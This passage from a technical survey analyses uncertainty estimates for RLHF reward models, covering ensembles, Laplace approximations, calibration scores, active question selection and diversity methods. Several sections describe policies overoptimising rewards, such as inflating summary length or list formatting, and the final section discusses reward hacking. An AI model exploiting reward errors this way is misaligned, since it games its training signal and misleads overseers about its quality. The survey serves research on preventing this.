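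A correlation of 0.36 is low, but even a perfect posterior would not bring it to 1, because the spread gives only the typical size of an error, and a particular error may be much smaller or larger. Suppose each error is drawn from a Gaussian whose standard deviation equals the spread, and the logarithm of the spread is normally distributed. The highest possible correlation then depends on how much the spread varies between comparisons.

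| About two thirds of spreads lie within this factor of the median | Rank correlation with a perfect spread |
|---|---|
| 1.35 | 0.30 |
| 1.65 | 0.45 |
| 2.7 | 0.69 |

If the comparisons in the dataset were about equally uncertain, 0.36 could be close to the best possible result. One way to estimate this limit is to treat one ensemble member as the truth, measure its distance from the average of the others, and correlate that distance with their spread. If the spread correlates much less strongly with the oracle's distance than with the left-out member's, the oracle differs from the ensemble in ways the spread doesn't capture.

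The small ensembles may also have had too few members for a precise estimate of their spread. If the members behave like independent Gaussian samples, a standard deviation estimated from three of them has an error of roughly 50%, compared with about 11% for 42. This drop in error alone would make the correlation rise with ensemble size. Gleave and Irving extrapolated that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough. This seems doubtful, because little measurement error remains beyond 42 members, and more members of the same kind cannot add a type of disagreement that the first 42 lack.

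Rank correlation also does not depend on the overall size of the spread. If every spread were ten times too small, the correlation would be the same, but a penalty proportional to the spread would also be ten times too small, and the policy would take far too much risk.

### Calibration of predictions and of bounds

The average predictions of Gleave and Irving's models were well calibrated. A model is calibrated if the judge prefers the first option in about 70% of the cases where the model predicts 70%, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins and averages the gap in each:

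$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\left|f_m-\bar p_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\bar p_m$ is their average, and $f_m$ is the share of cases in which the judge preferred the first option.

This formula uses only the average prediction, so, like the measures in the HMC comparison, it can't show whether the networks disagree. A model can also be well calibrated without predicting individual comparisons accurately. If judges prefer the first summary with probability 90% in half the cases and 30% in the other half, a model that predicts 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its prediction is off by 30 percentage points for every pair. If the evaluation includes each comparison in both orders, a model that always predicts 50% has a calibration error of zero.

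Zhou and Biyik's results have the same limitation. They concern average predictions and don't show that the Kalman filter's spread is the right size. The filter had the lowest calibration error of the five methods and came second on the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome), behind the ensemble with chosen questions. These results rest on one task and three seeds according to the figure's caption, but are pooled across tasks according to an appendix.

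*RewardUQ* tries to test the spread itself. It gives each answer an interval, $\bar r(x)\pm\beta u(x)$, where $u(x)$ is the spread. It then calculates the highest and lowest preference probabilities that the intervals for two answers allow. The expected bound calibration error counts only cases where the judge's observed preferences fall outside these bounds.

Extremely wide bounds therefore get a perfect score, and bounds with no width can also do well. If the spread is always zero, both bounds equal the prediction, and the bound error is half the ordinary calibration error, because every overestimate in one order is an underestimate in the other. A model with a calibration error of 0.02 and no spread would have a bound error of 0.01, the limit *RewardUQ* used when choosing settings. At the two model sizes it examined in detail, all four methods had a bound error below 0.01. This shows that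 the bounds were seldom badly wrong, but not that the spread was informative.

The main ranking in *RewardUQ* uses a different score. It treats a prediction as confident if the intervals for the two answers don't overlap. If $T$ and $F$ are the shares of correct and incorrect predictions, and $C_T$ and $C_F$ are the shares that are both confident and correct or confident and incorrect, the score is

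$$\frac{C_T}{T+0.2F}-\frac{C_F}{F+0.2T}$$

*RewardUQ* compared an ensemble of 20 small heads, an ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian linear head (the last-layer Laplace approximation without the curvature weights). It used three preference datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested the models on RewardBench, a standard collection of comparisons. The Bayesian linear head did best in most settings but trailed the ensemble of heads on one dataset.

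The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Some reward models started from general-purpose language models, and others from versions already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The head ensemble and the Bayesian linear head depend on a frozen encoder, so they benefited most from the preference training. When they started from general-purpose models, they did worse than dropout and the adapters, which also train the earlier layers.

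Better starting models may have scored higher mainly because they were more accurate. A model with no spread is confident about everything, so $C_T=T$ and $C_F=F$. Its score rises from 0.40 to 0.62 when its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, even though its uncertainty estimates are no better. In the detailed results, the specially trained models had both higher accuracy and more confident correct predictions. If the score used 0 instead of 0.2, a model with no spread would always score zero, making it easier to see what the spread adds.

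### Choosing questions for language models

Gleave and Irving also tested active learning with 4,096 human labels and a model of 417 million parameters. At each step they drew 16 random pairs of summaries from an existing dataset and labelled the pair that a selection rule ranked highest. They tried the variance of the ensemble's probabilities, uncertainty sampling, and Thompson sampling, which picks an ensemble member at random and takes the pair that member gives the highest reward. None of the rules did significantly better than random selection.

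They thought poor uncertainty estimates were largely to blame, but the weak correlation with error doesn't fully account for the result. If error and spread were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, the pair with the largest spread out of 16 would have an error about half a standard deviation above average, so the rule should still have found pairs with larger errors than usual.

There was also little room for improvement. After training on all of the roughly 93,000 comparisons, the same model's predictions matched the human labels only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 95% confidence interval was plus or minus 3 percentage points, so five runs per rule could easily have been too few to detect a gain of one or two points.

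More recent experiments have used richer pools of questions. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), Dwaracherla and colleagues generated 100 candidate answers to each prompt and let the selection rule choose two. A simulated judge then compared the two, using a much larger reward model than the learner's and sampling its choices from the Bradley-Terry model. They measured success by how often the judge preferred the learned reward's top-ranked answer to an ordinary answer from the language model.

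The best rule was double Thompson sampling. It draws a reward function at random from the surrogate posterior and picks the answer that function ranks highest, then draws new functions until one ranks a different answer highest. It needed far fewer questions than random selection to reach high performance. It also beat variance-based selection, although both used the same kind of reward model with a random index.

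For example, suppose answers A and B have estimated rewards of 3.0 and 2.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and answers C and D both have estimated rewards of −5 with a standard deviation of 2. The variance rule selects C and D for comparison, because the reward functions disagree most about which of them is better. Double Thompson sampling almost always selects A and B, because C and D have no realistic chance of being the best answer. If the aim were to predict the judge's preferences between all pairs, including bad answers, comparing C and D might be more useful.

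Cercola and colleagues combined these ideas with a last-layer Laplace approximation. They trained a reward model based on a language model with 70 million parameters, and used another reward model as the judge. They picked the first answer by Thompson sampling and the second by a mixture of two scores, one that favours strong answers and one that favours high variance in the predicted probability of winning. A setting $\alpha$ controls the mixture, from variance only at 0 to strength only at 1.

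| | 1,400 questions, three runs | 3,500 questions, one run |
|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | 56.1% | 54.9% |
| $\alpha=0$ (variance) | 59.6% | 58.7% |
| $\alpha=0.5$ | 59.7% | 61.6% |
| $\alpha=1$ (strength) | 59.3% | 63.5% |

The chosen questions gave higher accuracy in every setting, but the evidence that the Laplace spread was responsible is weak. The variance score made almost no difference with 1,400 questions, and the best result with 3,500 came without it. Thompson sampling still used the Laplace approximation to pick the first answer, but it was not compared with a rule that favours strong answers without using any spread. Dwaracherla and colleagues tested such a rule, which needed many more questions than double Thompson sampling. The larger experiment had only one run per setting, and random selection did slightly worse in it than with fewer questions, which suggests that the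 results vary a good deal between runs.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) studies active selection in online direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences between its own answers without a separate reward model. It compares random selection with selecting pairs by the language model's uncertainty and then by the difference in reward, using the same number of labels. Random selection was a strong competitor. A modern language model may already produce varied and relevant answers, leaving less for a selection rule to improve. The experiment doesn't use the spread of a reward ensemble, so it is evidence more about the pool of questions than about ensembles.

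The design that *RewardUQ* calls a head ensemble is still used to collect data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses one to calculate upper and lower bounds on each answer's reward. It does not establish how much a smaller ensemble or a smaller language model would reduce the quality of the selection.

### Separating the spread from the rule and the pool

Even an exact posterior may not beat random selection if the pool is well balanced. In the earlier example with two features, each weight has a standard normal prior and the judge picks the option with more of the relevant feature 80% of the time. Suppose 90% of the pairs in the pool vary only feature 1 and the rest vary only feature 2. A hundred random questions would reduce the standard deviation of the first weight to about 0.25, but that of the second only to 0.62. Always asking about the more uncertain weight would split the questions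 about evenly and reduce both to about 0.33. If half the pairs varied each feature, random selection would do equally well.

Asking many questions between updates can also waste labels. The highest-scoring pairs may be near copies of one another, so one answer would have settled most of them. A pair can also have a large spread because no other pair resembles it, and its label then improves few other predictions. In both cases the spread can measure uncertainty correctly and still lead to a poor choice of question.

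Successful active learning is also limited evidence that the spreads measure uncertainty about the reward. Selecting pairs by variance uses only the order of the spreads, so it often works even when their sizes are wrong. Disagreement caused by stopping training early, or a measure of novelty that ignores the labels, could pick many of the same pairs.

In the experiments of Zhou and Biyik, each surrogate chose its own questions and then learned from the answers, so a low score could mean poor questions or poor learning. A fairer comparison would take the questions that the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation each chose, and train the same separate reward model on each set. A control could shuffle the spreads among the pairs before selection. If shuffled spreads work as well as the real ones, the fault might still lie in the pool or the selection rule rather than the spreads. Repeating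 the test with an exact posterior, in a problem small enough to allow one, would show whether any spread could have done better.

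## Experiments on shared features and shared pretraining

Most reward ensembles for language models share an encoder or at least start from the same pretrained model. The shared part limits how the members can disagree, and adding members doesn't remove the limit. The reward-model experiments below used preferences or factuality labels, not demonstrations.

### Why equal features mean equal rewards

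If every member applies its own head $h_k$ to the features $z(x)$ from one encoder, then

$$r_k(x)=h_k(z(x)),\qquad z(x)=z(x')\;\Rightarrow\; r_k(x)=r_k(x')\ \text{ for every } k$$

When the heads share an encoder, two answers with the same features get the same mean reward and the same spread, and the heads never disagree about which one is better. This holds whether the heads are linear or small networks, and whether they come from different seeds, dropout masks or a last-layer Laplace approximation. For example, if the encoder has features for length and tone but none for whether a quotation is genuine, each head gives the same reward to an answer with a real quotation and an otherwise identical answer with an invented one.

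Exact matches are probably rare in large encoders, but near matches cause almost the same problem. If the head weights have covariance $\Sigma$ and no direction has a standard deviation above $\sigma$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}[r(x)-r(x')]=(z-z')^\top\Sigma\,(z-z')\le\sigma^2\lVert z-z'\rVert^2$$

With $\sigma=1$ and a feature difference of length 0.05, the standard deviation of the reward difference is at most 0.05. If the mean difference is zero, even a head two standard deviations above the mean predicts only a 52.5% chance that the judge prefers the genuine quotation. The ensemble's small spread looks like certainty that the judge has almost no preference, but it comes from the scale of the features, not from any label.

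How far this applies depends on what the members share.

| Design | What members share | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Heads on a frozen encoder | All features | The head |
| Heads on a jointly trained encoder | All features, though training can change them | The head |
| Separate fine-tuning from one model | Starting weights | The head, and features as far as fine-tuning changes them |
| Separate pretraining | Preference labels, and usually the architecture and type of text | Features from the start |

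The ten reward models of Banerjee and colleagues belong in the first row. Each is a head with 2,048 trainable weights on the same frozen Gemma language model. The ensemble takes up about 9 GB, whereas ten separate models would need about 90 GB. Because the heads share the same features, their widely varying scores for the answer about Superman can't come from different features.

Joint training can add a feature that the pretrained encoder lacked, but every head then gets the same new feature. Separate fine-tuning gives more freedom. If it changes the encoder's weights by a small amount $\delta_k$, the reward is approximately

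$$r_k(x)\approx w_k^\top\left(z_0(x)+J(x)\,\delta_k\right)$$

where $w_k$ is the member's linear head, $z_0$ is the pretrained encoder's output, and $J$ describes how that output responds to small weight changes. Both $z_0$ and $J$ are the same for every member. Two answers that are alike in both will still get nearly the same reward from all of them, so separate fine-tuning weakens the limit without removing it.

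### Five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues measured how much it matters whether reward models share a pretrained model. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Each model's random seed determined its initial weights and which sample of the text it saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times, which gave 25 reward models at each size.

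Two tasks used human preferences, one between summaries of Reddit posts and one between replies in a dialogue. The third trained models to score the factual accuracy of news summaries, using labels for whether one text follows from another. Within each task and model size, the 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data, with standard deviations of at most 0.8 percentage points for Reddit summaries, 0.7 for dialogue and 1.2 for factual accuracy. On Reddit summaries, average accuracy rose from 65.8% for the smallest models to 71.4% for the largest.

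The models differed much more about which answer was best. For each prompt, one reward model picked the best of $n$ answers, and the others scored its choice. The table shows the average loss in a second model's reward when the first model's choice replaces its own. These losses, calculated from the published averages, are for the best of 64 summaries or 32 replies. The last two columns show how often two models picked the same answer out of 16.

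| Task and model size | Reward lost, same pretraining | Reward lost, different pretraining | Same choice, same pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220M | 0.08 | 0.28 | 70% | 45% |
| Summaries, 770M | 0.16 | 0.56 | 65% | 39% |
| Summaries, 3B | 0.25 | 0.53 | 57% | 40% |
| Dialogue, 220M | 0.13 | 0.36 | 62% | 41% |
| Dialogue, 770M | 0.16 | 0.33 | 58% | 41% |
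| Dialogue, 3B | 0.20 | 0.33 | 55% | 44% |

Models from different pretraining seeds picked different answers more than half the time in every row. The reward losses show that many of these disagreements were not near-ties, though some could be. With 3-billion-parameter models, the summary a model scored highest out of 64 beat a random one by 2.2 on that model's own score. When another model chose the summary, the gain on the first model's score was 24% smaller if the two had different pretraining and 11% smaller if they had the same pretraining.

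The loss is a form of regret, so harmless offsets don't affect it. Models with the same pretraining overrated one another's choices, so an ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would understate the disagreement.

An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed would miss a smaller share of the disagreement between reward models as the models get larger. On summaries, the loss between models with the same pretraining was 27% of the loss between models with different pretraining for the smallest models, and 47% for the largest. On dialogue, these shares were 36% and 59%. Eisenstein and colleagues stress that the gap doesn't disappear with scale, which is true up to 3 billion parameters.

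If reward models with different pretraining seeds fit the labels equally well, their disagreement is evidence that the reward is ambiguous, even though the seed contains no information about the judge. The models' similar accuracies suggest, but don't prove, that they fit the labels equally well.

### Policies trained on the two kinds of ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. In a pretraining ensemble, each member was pretrained with a different seed. In a fine-tuning ensemble, the members shared a pretrained model and differed only in the fine-tuning seed. They scored the results with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same kind of data.

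For best-of-64 summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the chosen summary beat an ordinary one 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with the average of a fine-tuning ensemble and 90.0% with the average of a pretraining ensemble. For best-of-32 replies, the figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. These gains came from averaging. Subtracting the spread from the mean gave slightly worse results at this size, so the win rates are only weak evidence about whether the spread was informative.

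The differences were larger when a policy trained directly on the reward. The next table shows the evaluator's average score for dialogue policies that used the median reward of each ensemble. Training penalises the policies for drifting from the original language model, so a smaller penalty allows more optimisation.

| Reward model size | Penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
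|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| 220M | 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.45 | 1.66 |
| 220M | 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.15 | 1.17 |
| 770M | 0.025 | 1.51 | 2.09 | 2.38 |
| 3B | 0.025 | 2.32 | 2.43 | 2.54 |

With the smallest reward models, reducing the penalty eventually made the policy worse under all three methods. The pretraining ensemble delayed this decline and made it much smaller. With larger reward models, the policy trained with the pretraining ensemble kept improving, at least according to this evaluator.

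The evaluator could share errors with the reward models because it had learned from the same preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used a different language model, PaLM 2, to compare answers as well. Ensembles still did better than single models, but the PaLM 2 comparisons revealed more overoptimisation. They showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for best-of-32 replies.

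Ensembles helped less with factual accuracy, and the pretraining seed made little difference there. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models had learned to favor short summaries as a simple way to earn a high reward.

### Errors that every member shared

Reward models in an ensemble still made similar mistakes when their pretraining differed. Eisenstein and colleagues trained one policy on the average reward from such an ensemble and others on its individual members, then tracked how the outputs changed.

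On Reddit posts, the policy trained on the ensemble's reward wrote summaries about twice as long as before, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled. The summaries that human labelers preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, and copied only slightly more. The policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, since a summary that makes fewer specific claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

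In dialogue, the share of replies formatted as lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble. In the data, the share was about 8% among both preferred and rejected replies, so the labels do not obviously explain the rise. However, the share reached about 50% for only three of the five members, so this is weaker evidence than the change in length that all the members made the same error.

The experiment shows that the members' rewards pushed policies in the same direction, but not that the spread on the resulting answers was small. Five models can all reward length but by very different amounts, and the spread would then grow as summaries got longer. Testing this would require measuring the spread on the long summaries, after subtracting each member's reward for a normal summary.

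Some shared errors, such as the preference for length, probably come from the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues also suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same way far from the training data, and that dropout and epistemic neural networks may have the same problem, because neither accounts for how far an input is from that data.

### Three heads that matched a full ensemble

The results in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) seem to favour sharing an encoder. The paper compared three linear heads on one jointly trained encoder with three separate reward models, each based on a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. The policy was trained on the lowest of the three predictions, and a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the true reward. With a single reward model, the true reward rose and then fell as training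 continued. Both ensembles prevented most of the fall and reached similar scores.

This comparison could not measure the effect of separate pretraining, because all the reward models started from the same fine-tuned language model. The three separate models therefore formed a fine-tuning ensemble, the weaker kind in the T5 experiments. The stand-in for the true reward came from the same family of language models, so it may have shared some of their errors. If it also overvalued long answers, for example, its scores would not show that a policy had become too wordy.

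Policy scores are also a crude measure of spread. For three independent Gaussian predictions, the minimum is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean. If the heads had a spread of 0.2 and the separate models a spread of 0.4, the penalties would be about 0.17 and 0.34. A penalty that is the same for every answer doesn't change how the answers rank, so only differences in spread between answers affect the policy. With three runs per method, the experiment could detect a large difference in policy scores but might easily miss a moderate one.

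Training length also differed. Each separate model trained for three passes through the data, while the model with three heads needed only one. Fewer passes might reduce overfitting regardless of the extra heads. A cleaner test would train both designs for the same number of passes and compare their spreads on the same pairs of answers.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the task explains why their heads did well when Gleave and Irving had found only a weak correlation between spread and error. They describe the earlier ensembles as heads on a shared backbone, but Gleave and Irving fine-tuned a separate copy of the network for each member, so the two studies also tested different ensemble designs.

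### Feature collapse and distance-aware networks

An encoder can lose distinctions that its training task doesn't require. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies the extreme case, called feature collapse, in which an unfamiliar input gets the same features as a familiar one. The paper's models pass the encoder's features to a Gaussian process, which should be uncertain about inputs whose features are far from those of the training examples. If the encoder gives an unfamiliar input features close to those of the training examples, the Gaussian process is confident about it anyway.

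The usual training objective for these models encourages collapse. It includes a penalty, $\log\lvert K+\sigma^2I\rvert$, where $K$ contains the similarities between training examples in feature space and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. Training can reduce this penalty by moving the examples closer together in feature space. The Bradley-Terry loss has no such term, but it also does nothing to preserve features that the comparisons don't test.

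The remedy is to require the encoder to roughly preserve distances:

$$c_1\lVert x-x'\rVert\le\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert\le c_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The lower bound stops different inputs from being mapped to the same features, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from changing the features too much. Van Amersfoort and colleagues used residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, and spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch its input.

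One experiment tested whether uncertainty could separate familiar photographs of objects from unfamiliar photographs of house numbers. The score was the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5. For one model, the score rose from 0.498 without the constraint to 0.959 with it, and for another it rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained models also had different architectures, so the constraint may not explain the whole improvement.

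Spectral-normalised neural Gaussian processes (SNGP) use the same constraint with a Laplace approximation on the last layer. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), SNGP was competitive with a deep ensemble on images and on recognising what a user of a dialogue system wants. However, on a toy problem with a gap in the training data, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that SNGP's uncertainty in the gap was wide with 1,000 points but almost vanished with a million. The weights on a fixed number of features become well determined with enough examples, even when none are in the gap, which is a weakness for large preference datasets. The ordinary last-layer Laplace approximation also has a fixed number of features, so it should behave the same way.

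*Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) points out that SNGP captures only part of the uncertainty about a model, because it takes the encoder's features as given. For text, the choice of which distance to preserve also matters. Adding "not" barely changes an answer's wording but may reverse its value, while a complete paraphrase may leave its value the same. Preserving distances keeps the encoder from discarding information, but it doesn't make large distances correspond to large differences in how the judge values the answers.

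Work on current reward models gives mixed evidence about distance. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compared ordinary answers with answers from overoptimised policies, using distances in a reward model's feature space. The Mahalanobis distance

$$\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top C^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

separated the two groups clearly. Here $\mu$ is the average of the reference features and $C$ is their covariance, so a given change counts for more in a direction where ordinary answers vary little. Euclidean distance left a large overlap, and cosine distance was close to zero for almost every answer. The Mahalanobis distance closely resembles the spread from a last-layer Laplace approximation without the curvature weights, which also divides by the variation seen in training. This suggests that features from a single encoder can sometimes identify overoptimised answers.

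*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) trained language models on preferences with different values of $\beta$, a setting that keeps them close to the original model. At higher values, the models' answers were closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, but the reward ensemble disagreed about them more. The rank correlations were −1 and 1, though they were calculated across a set of $\beta$ values, not individual answers. The experiment also used cosine distance, which separated answers poorly in the 2025 study. The result is still a reason not to treat an ensemble's spread as a measure of distance from the data.

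### Shrinking disagreement in large networks

Ensembles can lose their spread even if the members share no features. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, starts with a large ensemble in which each member is the average of $M$ independently trained networks. If the predictions of single networks have variance $v$, the variance between members is $v/M$, which goes to zero as $M$ grows, even though the single networks disagree as much as before.

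Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups in different ways. As the groups got larger, the information gain calculated from the disagreement between them fell and became slightly worse at detecting unfamiliar images. The same thing happened with random forests, which learn no features, so the effect is distinct from feature collapse.

Kirsch suggests that a wide network may act like an average of many smaller ones. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, widening a layer reduced disagreement between the networks while accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch then searched one of the wide networks for ten subsets of its weights that each classified the training images well. These subsets recovered most of the disagreement found in an ordinary ensemble. The result is consistent with such averaging but, as Kirsch acknowledges, doesn't prove that averaging causes the drop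 in disagreement.

Infinitely wide networks with different seeds all learn the same function if their outputs start at zero. With the usual random initial outputs, they continue to disagree away from the training data, as the formula that He and colleagues use shows. Kirsch's supporting argument, that the disagreement vanishes regardless of the seeds, therefore holds only when the outputs start at zero.

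The fall in disagreement may also do less harm than it seems. On the digit task, the wider networks distinguished familiar from unfamiliar images slightly better, so ranking images by spread remained useful even though the spreads shrank. Rescaling could correct a uniform fall of this kind, but it couldn't recover a distinction that all the encoders had lost.

Kirsch did not test reward models. In *RewardUQ*, larger reward models tended to be more overconfident, which limited their scores. For the ensemble of small heads, bound calibration error also rose sharply with a general-purpose encoder of 32 billion parameters. *RewardUQ* attributes that rise to overfitting, and the heads shared a frozen encoder, so the rise isn't a clear example of the effect Kirsch describes.

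### Training members to disagree

An obvious response is to add a term to the loss that rewards disagreement. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested four such terms on 574 ensembles of image classifiers. They split the loss of the average prediction into two parts:

$$\text{ensemble loss}=\text{average loss of the members}-\text{diversity}$$

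More diversity helps an ensemble only if the members' own losses rise by less than the diversity does. Encouraging diversity improved 73% of 86 ensembles of small networks. It harmed 61% of 134 ensembles of large networks and made no significant difference to another 29%.

The large networks were usually confident and right, and disagreement doesn't improve such predictions. If two networks each give the right class a probability of 99%, the loss of their average is 0.01. If the diversity term pushes one of them down to 80%, the average falls to 89.5% and the loss rises to 0.11. Abe and colleagues found that most of the predictions whose diversity increased would have been correct without the increase.

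Reward models may suffer less from this problem. The preference-trained T5 models agreed with human labels only about 65% to 71% of the time, so they probably made fewer predictions that were both confident and correct. Abe and colleagues also found that large regression ensembles could benefit from diversity, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. This may apply to rewards, which also have no upper or lower limit. The study scored the average prediction and not the spread, so a slightly worse average might be acceptable if the spread became much more informative.

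They also found that choosing better networks usually helped more than choosing more varied ones. The T5 results are partly consistent with this, though diversity seems to help more when the policy optimises harder. A single 3-billion-parameter reward model chose winning summaries 85.3% of the time, compared with 85.0% for five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models, which have more parameters in total. But when a policy was trained on summaries with the smallest penalty, it scored about 2.0 using the five smaller models and 1.7 using the single large one.

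Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, applied a diversity term to reward models with low-rank adapters. Each adapter is a product $B_nA_n$, where $A_n$ selects a few directions in a layer's input. They stack the matrices $A_1,\dots,A_N$ into one matrix $A$ and encourage a large value of

$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F}$$

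The numerator, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. For two members with one direction each, the ratio is 1 if the directions are the same and 1.41 if they are at right angles.

The term may have little effect at the start of training, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are already almost at right angles. With five adapters of rank 8 and an input of 4,096 dimensions, the ratio begins at about 99.9% of its maximum. The term can stop adapters from becoming similar later, but different directions in $A$ don't guarantee different rewards, because $B$ determines how the network uses them.

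The loss that Zhai and colleagues give has a more serious weakness, because it applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the members' average reward rather than to each member's reward. Adding any function $g(x)$ to one member's reward and subtracting it from another's leaves the average, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The members can therefore disagree even about pairs whose ranking is clear from the labels, so their spread need not reflect the uncertainty that remains given the data.

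With Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), accuracy on human preferences was 71.0% for an ordinary adapter ensemble and 72.0% with the diversity term. With a smaller model (about 330 million parameters), both ensembles scored 69.7%. The calibration errors, between 0.48 and 0.52, are hard to interpret. According to the formula, the researchers grouped pairs by the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The pairs in each group then count as either all correct or all incorrect, so the error mostly measures how far the predictions are from certainty.

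Results were more encouraging in a test during policy training. As the policy drifted from the original model, the ordinary ensemble's spread rose quickly and then levelled off, so it couldn't distinguish good answers from overoptimised ones. With the diversity term, the spread rose more gradually and kept rising. The policy still overoptimised when it trained on the average reward, and stopped only after the researchers added a penalty for the spread.

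### Repulsion between members

Repulsive ensembles have a stronger theoretical basis. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, add a force that pushes members apart during training. The update for member $i$ moves its weights in the direction

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\log P(\theta_i\mid D)-\frac{\sum_j\nabla_{\theta_i}k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}{\sum_j k(\theta_i,\theta_j)}$$

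where the kernel $k$ is large when two members are similar. The first term pulls a member towards weights with high posterior probability, and the second pushes it away from the others. With infinitely many members and a suitable kernel, the ensemble converges to the posterior. The force therefore has a definite strength, unlike a diversity term with an arbitrary coefficient. A practical ensemble of five or ten members doesn't have this guarantee.

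Pushing ensemble members' weights apart may not change their predictions, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function. Comparing predictions avoids this but requires a choice of inputs. Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, argue that forcing disagreement on the training data harms the fit. They instead compare predictions on unlabelled data from elsewhere, or on training images with their patches shuffled so that the original labels no longer apply.

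Their version adds several heads to one shared network, which makes it practical for large pretrained models. They say that retraining the heads is enough only if the network avoids feature collapse. This follows from the shared-feature argument. If an unfamiliar answer has the same features as a familiar one, repulsion can only increase the spread of the heads' predictions equally for both, and the heads still can't disagree about which answer is better.

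For reward models, unlabelled text is easy to get, since a language model can generate answers unlike those in the preference data. The choice of these answers would partly determine where the ensemble is uncertain, much as a prior does. The repulsion should act on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, because otherwise adding a different constant to each head's rewards would be enough to satisfy it.

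*POETS* (2026) keeps adapters on a shared language model different from one another more simply, by training the adapters and the shared network at different learning rates. In the best setting, a measure of diversity came close to its maximum after 5% of training and then slowly declined. However, the ensemble members were policies, and the aim was to explore widely before settling on one good policy. A learning rate chosen for that purpose doesn't make how much the members disagree match the uncertainty in a set of preferences.

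### Different base models

Separate pretraining has the clearest experimental support among these remedies, but few groups can afford to pretrain five large models for one ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained T5 models, which have up to 3 billion parameters. For larger reward models, starting from language models that different companies have already released would be cheaper.

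*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models based on Llama and Gemma differed systematically in the values they favoured. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models with the same source and amount of preference data, and similar differences appeared in the probabilities that the base models assign to words. This is a reason to expect useful differences between reward models built on different base models. The members of an ensemble built only on Llama, or only on Gemma, would probably share a bias that the ensemble's spread doesn't reveal.

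The study measured these biases, not the quality of an ensemble's spread. In an ensemble that mixes base models, a weaker model may disagree with the others just because it fits the preferences less well, so one would have to compare the models' losses on held-out labels before treating their disagreement as reward ambiguity.

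## Tests in which a policy is optimised against the reward

A reward model can do well on held-out comparisons and still be unsafe to optimise. Held-out answers resemble the training data, but policy training favours whichever answers score highest, including those the model overrates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that people first estimate the objective from data and then optimise it adaptively, so the answers keep changing in response to the estimate.

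Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in 1,000 by 10 points. Only about 0.2% of random comparisons contain such an answer, so held-out accuracy hardly changes. But if the model is used to select the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, the chance that at least one of them is overrated is 1% for 10 answers, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 12,500.

Reinforcement learning can find the same answers without a large $n$. With the usual KL penalty for drifting from the original policy $\pi_0$, weighted by a coefficient $\beta$, the best policy is

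$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. If every other answer has a reward of 0 and $\beta$ is 1, the overrated answers rise from 0.1% of the policy's output to 96%. With $\beta=5$ they stay below 1%, but the policy also learns less from rewards that are correct.

An ensemble can help if its members make different mistakes. If each of five networks independently overrated one answer in 1,000, all five would overrate only one answer in $10^{15}$. However, the 2026 paper *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* warns that using different seeds or models does not guarantee different errors on the answers that optimisation reaches.

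### Objectives that use the spread

The simplest ensemble objective is the mean reward $\bar r(x)$, which ignores the spread. Conservative objectives lower the reward where the networks disagree. Two common ones are the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

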